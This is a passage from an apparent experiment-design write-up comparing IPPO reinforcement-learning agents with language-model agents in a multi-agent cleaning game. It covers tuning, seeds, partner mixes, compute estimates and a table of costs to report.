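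For tuning, each side gets eight candidates and three development seeds that are never used for scoring. The IPPO candidates should vary the batch size, the number of passes over each batch and the clipping limit $\varepsilon$. SocialJax sets this limit at 0.2. Yu and colleagues recommend a lower value, but their evidence comes from StarCraft. Someone should read a sample of the language model's logs before scoring begins, because the leaderboard's researchers discovered only after their runs that one agent's prompt contained examples from the test.

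The language-model team plays scored games before any practice and again after four practice games (4,000 environment steps), with its notes frozen during scoring. IPPO collects 256,000 steps before its first round of updates and is scored after 1, 4, 39, 390 and 1,172 rounds, the last at 3 × 10⁸ steps. The two learning curves therefore don't overlap in environment steps. An IPPO variant with much smaller batches, or a learner that practises on its own model of the game, would help to fill the gap.

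The main scores are measured with the clock paused while agents choose their actions. To answer the question about running costs, the finished agents also play with simulated delay at 10 seconds, 1 second and 0.1 seconds per step. In these runs, an agent stands still while its reply is pending.

**Partners.** Agents from each team play first with their own teammates, then with members of separately trained teams. They also play in two mixed groups modelled on Melting Pot. One has four tested agents and three partners that never clean, and the other has three tested agents and four partners that almost always clean. Finally, language-model and IPPO agents play together, rotating through the seats so that no starting position favours either kind.

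**Seeds.** Each version of each agent gets ten independent runs, using either ten networks trained from different random weights or ten language-model teams with separate practice histories. At every checkpoint, a network plays 100 scored games and a language-model team plays two, and the analysis treats each run as one result. If the runs vary as much as Guo and colleagues' best ones did, the average would be accurate to about ±240 points with ten runs, compared with ±840 with three.

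For both instructions, the language models' practice and paused scoring require 1.12 million replies. With 27 billion parameters and 4,000-token prompts, these replies would take about 530 hours on one A100 at 40% of its peak speed. The 20 IPPO training runs would take roughly 60 to 100 hours. These estimates exclude tuning, live games and mixed teams. If money runs short, the experimenter should drop some conditions before reducing the number of runs.

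The reporting sheet has an entry for every cost that could change the result:

| Entry | Scratch-trained agent | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reward formula | Exact instruction |
| Information | Observation format | Full prompt, object names, any route-finding help |
| Experience before scoring | Environment steps and agent transitions | Practice steps, notes kept, developers' trial games |
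| Tuning | Settings tried, steps, FLOP, working hours | Prompts tried, games played, tokens, working hours |
| Computation to build | Training FLOP and chip time | Pretraining FLOP if known, plus any further training |
| Cost per decision | FLOP | Tokens read, cached and written; FLOP, or price with date |
| Speed | Response latency, hardware, steps missed | The same, plus provider |
| Identity | Saved weights and code | Model version, reasoning setting, dates of use |
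| Evaluation size | Training runs, games per run | Practice histories, games per history |
| Results with each set of partners | Apples per agent, total cleaning, how evenly agents shared both | The same, plus invalid replies |

If the experimenter didn't measure something, the entry should stay blank, as *PACE* recommends. Readers can't tell a guess from a measurement once both are in the table.
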